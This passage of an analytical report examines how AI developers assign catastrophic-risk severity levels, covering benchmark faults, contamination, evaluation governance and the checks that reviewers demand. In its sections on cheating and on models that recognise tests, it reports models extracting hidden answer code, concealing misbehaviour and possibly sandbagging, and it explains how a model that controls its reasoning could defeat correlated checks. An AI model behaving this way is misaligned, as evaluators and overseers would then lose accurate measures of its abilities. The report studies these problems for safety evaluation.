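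These successes still don't translate directly into a level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, and the one relevant here requires it to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many". In Irregular's tests, Astra also successfully attacked other browsers, phones and cloud databases, but no fully hardened targets, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Those seven failures are weak evidence of a limit. Even if the challenges were a random sample of similar ones, Astra might still be able to solve 35% of them. Deciding that Astra met the definition therefore took judgment. The decision looks sound, because if missing a Critical model is 20 times as bad as wrongly calling a model Critical, OpenAI could have been 90% sure that Astra fell short and still have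 been right to call it Critical.

### Pass marks in biology

Scores played a larger part in OpenAI's decision about biology. The company ran four tests for the High level and compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
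| Finding errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. A rule that required passing every test would have given a lower level. The system card doesn't state how many passes would have been enough, so an outsider can't work out what OpenAI would have done if Astra had passed only two.

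The multiple-choice result depends on how testers count refusals. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals among 60 questions. Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes, but the second rule would give 100% to a model that refused every question. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra would then have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold. The result is therefore fairly robust, although the questions that a model refuses may not be as hard as the ones it answers.

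The one result that looks like a clear failure is uncertain. The test has only 108 questions, so chance could move Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% by about 9 points either way, just enough to reach the 54% threshold. The thresholds are also uncertain because they are based on so few people. OpenAI set this one at the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists, and the one for unpublished methods at the same percentile among only 12. Two or three strong or weak participants could shift either threshold noticeably.

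For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra passed none of them. It scored 0.528 on one, against a threshold of 0.600, and 0.45 on another, against a threshold of 0.75. No human baseline exists for most of this work, so OpenAI set the thresholds through internal discussion and expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for the three newest tests. OpenAI says that setting them was difficult and expects to change them.

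### Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5

Anthropic relied more heavily on judgement when it classified Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model has CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. Anthropic based this conclusion on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier classification. These weaknesses limited how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

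The finding on Opus 5.5 is therefore only as reliable as the one on Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 finding and concluded that most of it came from red-teaming. Experts and non-experts had worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These are sensible things to look for, since a team designing a new weapon would need all of them, but they are hard to score, and a different panel might have been more impressed. The result was also arguably close. In June, Anthropic had said it was much less clear that the previous model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2 than it had been for earlier models.

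Comparing a new model with its predecessor saves work and is quite reliable for a single step. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the same reasoning for an earlier model, provided that its lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. But small differences add up over several steps. Suppose the threshold is 10 points above model A, and each new model is 3 points better than the last. Models B, C, D and E each differ "only modestly" from their predecessor, but E is 12 points above A, past the threshold. The developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with A as well, or with a fixed description of what a model at the threshold would do.

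Developers also have to rely on judgement when the tests become too easy. thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer separated models, so the company was relying on "vibes". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, which is about an earlier model, thezvi had argued that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume that it has the property or admit that it needed better tests. This is a good default, and the cost rule supports it, since perfect scores leave little reason to think that the probability of the model having the property is below 5%. A developer can still overrule the scores if it can name something essential that they don't measure. Anthropic named such weaknesses for CB-2, which makes its decision easier to defend than one based on a general impression.

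Other grades can change without any new score. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests.

Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards that it had applied to its Fable models. These safeguards reduce the harm from a miss. If they make a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times, the probability at which the higher level becomes the better choice rises from about 5% to 9%. How much they reduce the harm depends on whether they would stop a well-funded team of experts, the kind of user that CB-2 is about.

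## Checking whether the result can be trusted

A severity level can be wrong even if the developer ran every test carefully and combined the scores sensibly. The model may have failed a test because the answer key was wrong, or passed because it found the answer somewhere. A reviewer should worry most about errors that make a model look less capable than it is, because missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

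### Faulty items

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 deleted problems, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI had first estimated that 7% were faulty. Most test builders should expect a higher error rate, because errors are easier to avoid when, as with FrontierMath, expert mathematicians write and vet the problems and a computer can check the answers.

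OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software projects and hidden tests check the result. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and engineers, with five on each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

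Some of the faults lower a model's score. A hidden test may require a detail missing from the instructions, or the instructions may point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other faults raise the score, because the hidden tests check too little and an incomplete solution passes. The best models passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%). The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so these models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the solution before.

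When a test is used to assign a severity level, the dangerous faults are those that lower scores, because they make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose the hospital developer clears any model that solves fewer than 60% of its short hacking tasks, but errors make 30% of the tasks impossible. A model that can solve 80% of the sound tasks will score only 56% (80% of 70%), and the developer will clear it.

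Secret tests of dangerous capability probably have similar faults, and fewer people can find them. Experts wrote FrontierMath's problems and Epoch has published only twelve of them, but the benchmark still had errors. A test about a pathogen may have only a handful of cleared reviewers, and checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that nobody should run.

Anthropic found a fault of this kind in a biology test that it ran on Mythos 5.1. The model has to design DNA that would get past suppliers' safety screening, and software scores the designs. Anthropic believes the software may reject some approaches that would work and accept some designs that wouldn't. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for 1 of 10 targets, but with scoring this unreliable, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do in practice. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

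Outsiders can occasionally spot a problem without seeing the questions. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that in one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had set a threshold at five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%. That could make sense on a scale that goes above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the scale.

The builder should check any item that every model fails in the same way, as well as items that weak models pass and strong ones fail. AI agents can help. In OpenAI's audit, they caught the same broad types of fault as the engineers, but they undercounted lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. For a secret test, the builder could also publish the share of items that reviewers found faulty, which would help outsiders judge the result without helping an attacker.

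### Contamination and saturation

Contamination normally raises a score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason the company stopped using an older coding test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after the audit. Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

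Testers can detect contamination by comparing scores on old and new items of equal difficulty, and can prevent it by using unpublished data. Two of the biology tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 use unpublished genetic sequences, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

A rule-out test supports a low level only when the model fails it, which rarely happens once the test is saturated and nearly every new model passes. A pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is above a threshold. If 99% of models above the threshold and 95% of those below it would pass the test, a pass raises that chance only to 21%. The developer still needs some other reason for choosing a low level.

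Anthropic didn't run its tests of whether a model could automate AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It still placed the model below the threshold, mainly because staff who had used it extensively didn't think it was close to replacing senior researchers, and internal measures didn't show that AI had doubled the pace of research for any sustained period. METR's outside testing was consistent with this conclusion. The evidence is relevant, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed many of the internal measures from its public report. The company also said in August that it was less confident than before in its "low" rating for this risk, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

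A developer may also set aside a high score because the test has saturated. In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range for "Tier 2" harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the targets were simulated people. That is fair, but an inconclusive result doesn't support the lower tier. If a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, the developer should use the higher tier until it has a harder test.

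Thresholds can change while the tests are losing their value. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. The new wording is arguably more precise, but a model below the new threshold might have been above the old one. A reviewer who doesn't know about the change could mistake the new classification for evidence that the model is less capable.

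Builders therefore need harder tests in reserve. These tests may not stay useful for long, since AISI's hardest network separated the best models for only one round of testing.

### Cheating

A model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

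| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR normally scores cheating as failure. This can make a model look too weak, because it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Scoring cheating as success makes the model look too strong if it couldn't have solved the task without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long time horizon. If a severity level began at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative.

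METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would make the model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which was already several months old. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion is plausible, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which a battery should detect.

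Scoring cheating as failure also makes models hard to compare, because some cheat far more than others. On CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for the same Claude model and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two equally able models could therefore get very different scores if one cheats in most attempts. The rates also differ between the two tests, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect them.

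Testers can find cheating by reading the records of successful attempts as well as failed ones. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, because a new measurement is better than arguing about how to score the old one. If there isn't time, the developer can report the score under all three rules and assign the highest level that any of them gives. In a hacking test, the developer should also examine how the model cheated, because a model that broke into the marking software has demonstrated some of the skill the test measures.

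### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which would lead evaluators to assign a capable model too low a level.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of US models.

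In a November 2026 study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models through a test of whether they respect warnings, then looked at comparable cases from users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. References to being in a test appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

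Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort its score in either direction. People usually fear that it will make models behave better, but in one comparison all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is probably because they often misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions and so treated the warnings as a trick. The comparison is approximate because the real cases matched the test cases only roughly.

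A model's written reasoning doesn't always mention that it has recognised a test, so Anthropic also examines models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down, or by how much.

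Evaluators can check whether a model's recognition of a test affected the result by locating the internal activity that accompanies that recognition, suppressing it, and running the test again. Anthropic used this check on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. According to thezvi, suppression modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour in Opus 4.6, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. The check depends on finding the right internal activity, and suppressing it may also disrupt the model in other ways.

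These studies measured whether models recognise tests and how they then behave, but not whether recognising a test lowers scores on tests of dangerous capability. There is much less evidence about that effect. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

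Evaluators have several other ways to look for hidden ability:

- They can train the model further on a few correct answers. A small amount of training shouldn't teach a difficult skill, so a large jump in the score suggests that the model already had it.
- They can compare the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. A large gap suggests that the model refused or held back.
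- They can look for strange patterns, such as a model that fails easy items but passes hard ones, or one that scores far below its predecessor in a single subject.
- They can make the test look more like ordinary work, for example by fixing inconsistencies in simulated files and tools.

None of these checks is conclusive. Extra training can teach the system something new, and a strange pattern may come from uneven ability or a faulty test.

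### Whether low scores are still worth anything

Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could now go undetected before release. A stronger claim is that low scores are now worthless. If a dangerous model can recognise a test and has some reason to fail it, it will score the same as a harmless model, however often testers repeat the test.

A sandbagging model has to get past every check, and the checks work in different ways. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its low-scoring model is above the threshold and sandbagging. The developer runs three checks, each of which would catch sandbagging 70% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Three clean results then lower the chance of sandbagging from 20% to 0.7%.

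But if all three checks rely on the model's written reasoning, a model that controls its reasoning could defeat them all at once. Three clean results would then be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance would fall only to 7%. With a 5% cut-off for assigning the higher level, the same clean results could justify either level, depending on whether the checks share this weakness. The developer should care more about how different the checks are than how many it runs.

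GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. By the same reasoning, if future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

Low scores from current models still seem to be useful evidence. To hide a skill, a model would have to perform poorly in every test format, under extra training, and in everyday work where the skill is useful. There is also more evidence for ordinary causes of low scores, such as refusals and faulty test items, than for sandbagging. However, models' awareness of being tested has risen since researchers measured its modest effects in Opus 4.6, so developers need to repeat that measurement on each new model and include capability tests.

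### Whether written scores predict practical success

A test can be free of faults and cheating and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found widespread weaknesses in how benchmark developers defined the ability, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The review covered published benchmarks, so it doesn't show how good companies' private tests are, but the people who build private tests often have the same training and habits.

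For catastrophic risk, the important question is whether success on a test predicts success in practice. Biology is the most disputed case. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, examined what eight companies had published about their biological tests. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common public tests because it covers practical know-how. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, whose builders inserted errors into published laboratory methods and asked models to find them. It isn't clear that these errors resemble the ones people make, and an attacker could look up the correct method.

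Sceptics think even a good written test misses the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. Some laboratory skills come only from doing the work by hand, and a model can't pass them on in text. Suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without anyone noticing. A design also needs repeated physical testing, so a better plan on paper may not save an attacker much time.

Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely cover these obstacles, but think the sceptics may overstate them. Expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to a laboratory. Know-how that people *can* put into words also matters, and models have improved at it. Anthropic took a similar view when it released Claude Opus 4. It said that rising scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out meaningful help from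 the model, but didn't claim that the model would enable a novice to make a weapon.

Ho and Berg thought that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding safeguards. These two views are consistent if a developer needs only reasonable doubt to add safeguards but strong evidence to remove them.

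Practical evidence since then hasn't settled the dispute. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had too few successes to show whether AI helped novices with the whole task. In a planning exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner paired five biologists with AI experts and gave them 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an invented disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that AI can make up for much of a lack of specialist knowledge, but nobody tested whether the plans would work, and five teams are a very small sample.

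Ho and Berg and the Frontier Model Forum suggest running laboratory studies periodically, perhaps every six months, instead of for each release. If researchers gave the novices in such a study several models with different scores on written tests, the results could also help show whether those scores predict how well novices do in the laboratory.

### Why low scores need more support

If a model takes over a practice network by a legitimate route, that is evidence that it can take over that network. The network may still have been unrealistically weak, or the model may have seen the solution, but a reviewer can usually investigate by reading the record and repeating the attempt on a corrected version. A failure has many more possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of computing budget, lacked a tool, been given an impossible task, or deliberately underperformed.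 Before accepting a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability, the reviewer has to rule out the other causes.

Ho and Berg appear to say the opposite, that a poor result on a biology benchmark is a good sign that the model adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. The two positions are compatible because judging risk from a test result takes two inferences, from the score to the model's ability and from the ability to real harm. A high score is good evidence that the model has the tested ability, but weaker evidence that people could use it to cause a catastrophe. If a model lacked an ability that an attack requires, that would be strong evidence against the attack, but a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

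Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 shows how hard it is to rule out other causes of a low result. Anthropic relied on findings from red-teamers, most of whom had used an earlier version without safety training. That version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses the red-teamers reported were worse in it than in the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. That seems reasonable, but some of the evidence for a low level came from a version that was probably worse than the one Anthropic released.

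The three chemists who rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave also disagreed. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. The low rating may reflect a harder scenario, less skill at using the model, or a stricter reading of the scale. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement, so a cautious developer would find out why the third score was so low.

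### The evidence to demand

Before accepting a low level, a reviewer should ask the developer to run the test on an older model known to have the ability, using the same equipment and instructions. If the older model fails too, the fault is probably in the test. If it passes and the new model fails, the reviewer can then consider explanations specific to the new model.

| Other explanation for a low score | What the reviewer should ask for |
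|---|---|
| Faulty items | Proof that someone solved each item by the intended route, and the share of items that independent reviewers found faulty |
| Refusals | Scores from a version without safety training, a count of any remaining refusals, and a comparison with the final model on harmless tasks |
| Weak elicitation | Scores at several computing budgets, up to the point where they stop rising |
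| Bad luck | Enough attempts that the upper end of the margin of error is below the threshold |
| Cheating scored as failure | A repeat without the loophole, or a score that stays below the threshold when cheating counts as success |
| Sandbagging | At least two clean checks that work in different ways, with only one relying on the model's written reasoning |
| The wrong obstacle | An explanation of why an attacker couldn't succeed without the tested ability, or get it from someone else |
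| No link to practice | Results of a practical trial with a model at least as capable, or an admission that none exists |

The reviewer also needs at least one relevant test that the model clearly failed, or an explanation of what else keeps the model below the threshold and how someone could have found out if that explanation were wrong. A developer that can't provide either may still be right about its model, but it should use the safeguards for the higher level until it can provide one.

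## Who sets the thresholds, who tests and what is published

A reviewer can see the evidence behind a severity level only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. In late 2026, developers assign most levels to their own models, and outside testers mostly work with whatever access the company gives them. The United States has created a government test for hacking ability but has published almost nothing about it.

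### Four jobs

Grading a model involves four jobs:

- setting the scale, which means writing the levels and thresholds;
- keeping the tests, which includes guarding the questions and replacing those that have become too easy;
- running the tests on each new model;
- deciding which level the results support.

For explosives, a United Nations committee writes the scale and the test methods, laboratories run the tests, and a national authority makes the final decision. An AI company with its own framework does all of this itself for its own product.

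Suppose the hospital developer finds that 27% of teams succeed with its model, just above the 25% threshold for level 3. It could raise the threshold to 30%, add harder tests, rerun the trial with a smaller computing budget, or call the result inconclusive. Each of these might be justified, but an outsider who saw only "level 2" in the final report couldn't tell whether the developer had done any of them.

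Giving all four jobs to a government agency removes the commercial motive, but an agency that both sets a threshold and applies it can change what the threshold means from one case to the next. If nobody else sees the questions, the agency may also never learn that some of the answers are wrong.

Having one body both run the tests and set the standards is much less risky when the results are public. The US road safety regulator crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards, as the Associated Press describes in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One agency does most of the work, but anyone can check the data for its mistakes.

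### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order therefore creates a single threshold and doesn't cover biology.

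The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models.

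The NSA director makes the final determination, but people disagree about whether that includes setting the threshold. In an October analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu reads the order as letting the director both set the standard and judge models by it. IAPS, a think tank, reads it as having several agencies set the threshold together, after which the director decides which models have reached it. The second reading separates the two jobs somewhat better, but the director still has a role in both because the NSA is one of the agencies that write the benchmark.

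*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. Few other organisations know as much about attacks on well-defended systems, which is a good reason to involve it. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a use for the ability it is grading. Classifying a model as "covered" gives the government early access to it, which could tempt the agency to set the threshold low.

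The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. A thirty-day review is long enough for automated tests on practice networks, where the best models take a day or two per attempt. It is tight for anything that needs expert judgement, since OpenAI took 25 days to classify Astra with its own staff and full access to the model. An eight-week trial with human participants wouldn't fit. The Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

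### What has happened since August

The White House met its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

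OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". The public therefore heard about the review from OpenAI itself, and didn't find out whether Astra counted as a covered model.

By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

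The government's civilian testers have become less independent. They work at NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money, which it needs. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, and has no permanent director. It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models.

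The framework is formally voluntary, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. In the eight weeks after the order, it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. If so, they face something like a licensing system without the usual deadlines, written reasons and appeals.

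### How much to keep secret

The usual argument for secrecy is that the tests contain knowledge about attacks. A columnist at Semafor adds that the framework's main purpose is to give the US government a head start in learning what new models can do. That would help it attack and defend computer systems, so it would want to keep the findings private anyway. The columnist also suspects that there is little to hide yet, because nobody has a mature method for evaluating these models. This seems plausible, but it weakens the case for secrecy, since immature methods most need outside criticism.

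De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, and that some technical details should stay classified. De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the tests secret, as the United States has done with export controls. For decades, the US government published the encryption key length above which exporters had to comply, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish which cyber abilities trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA director reaches a decision.

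A published threshold for capability would be less predictable than one for encryption exports, though still better than none. An exporter can look up the key length in its own product, but a developer has to test whether its model "can break into well-defended networks", and two testers may disagree about the answer.

A threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply, because a developer knows before training starts how much computing a model will use. De Mooy notes that several American proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations during training, while the EU uses 10²⁵. But a developer can plan a training run that stays just under the limit, and more efficient methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Further training can also add abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore recommends using computing power only to decide which models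 to test.

De Mooy's case is strongest for information that would be of little use to an attacker. The government could publish how many models it reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It could also announce promptly when it has restricted a model, and why. Congress could then notice if, for example, every review ended in approval.

### An assessor between the developer and the NSA

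Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the benchmark classified but let someone other than the NSA check the work. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

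These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the centres, and Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. An assessor in that position would probably catch a faulty test, but might find it harder to say that the NSA had misjudged a model. Reporting its findings to Congress as well as to the agencies would help.

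Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have early access, and the government hasn't said how it selected them. The selection matters for safety as well as for business, because a hospital that gets a powerful hacking model a month before criminals do can fix its systems first.

### Other arrangements

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements and often publishes its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill. AISI nearly lost that access in September. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* recounts a Politico report, based on two unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until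 the US government had tested them. AISI said in a letter that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release.

On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Other countries also lose if Britain is shut out, because AISI has its own tests and equipment and could notice something American testers missed.

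On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need, partly because risks now appear during development as well as after release. AISI says it isn't trying to mandate requirements, but that agreed best practice could later inform formal standards. This gives it some influence over the scale but no power to enforce it. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check developers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

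CAISI also depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The companies supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. These conditions are good for measuring ability, but the agreements don't let CAISI assign a level or stop a release.

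The European Commission has more legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer define its own tiers, and the Commission has to judge the developer against them.

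California's Senate Bill 53 also relies on the developer's scale. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems, and without enough qualified testers the state would mostly have to take the companies' word.

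Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft federal bill in October 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could also block a release that threatened harm above the bill's limits, a power that neither the executive order nor California's law provides. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

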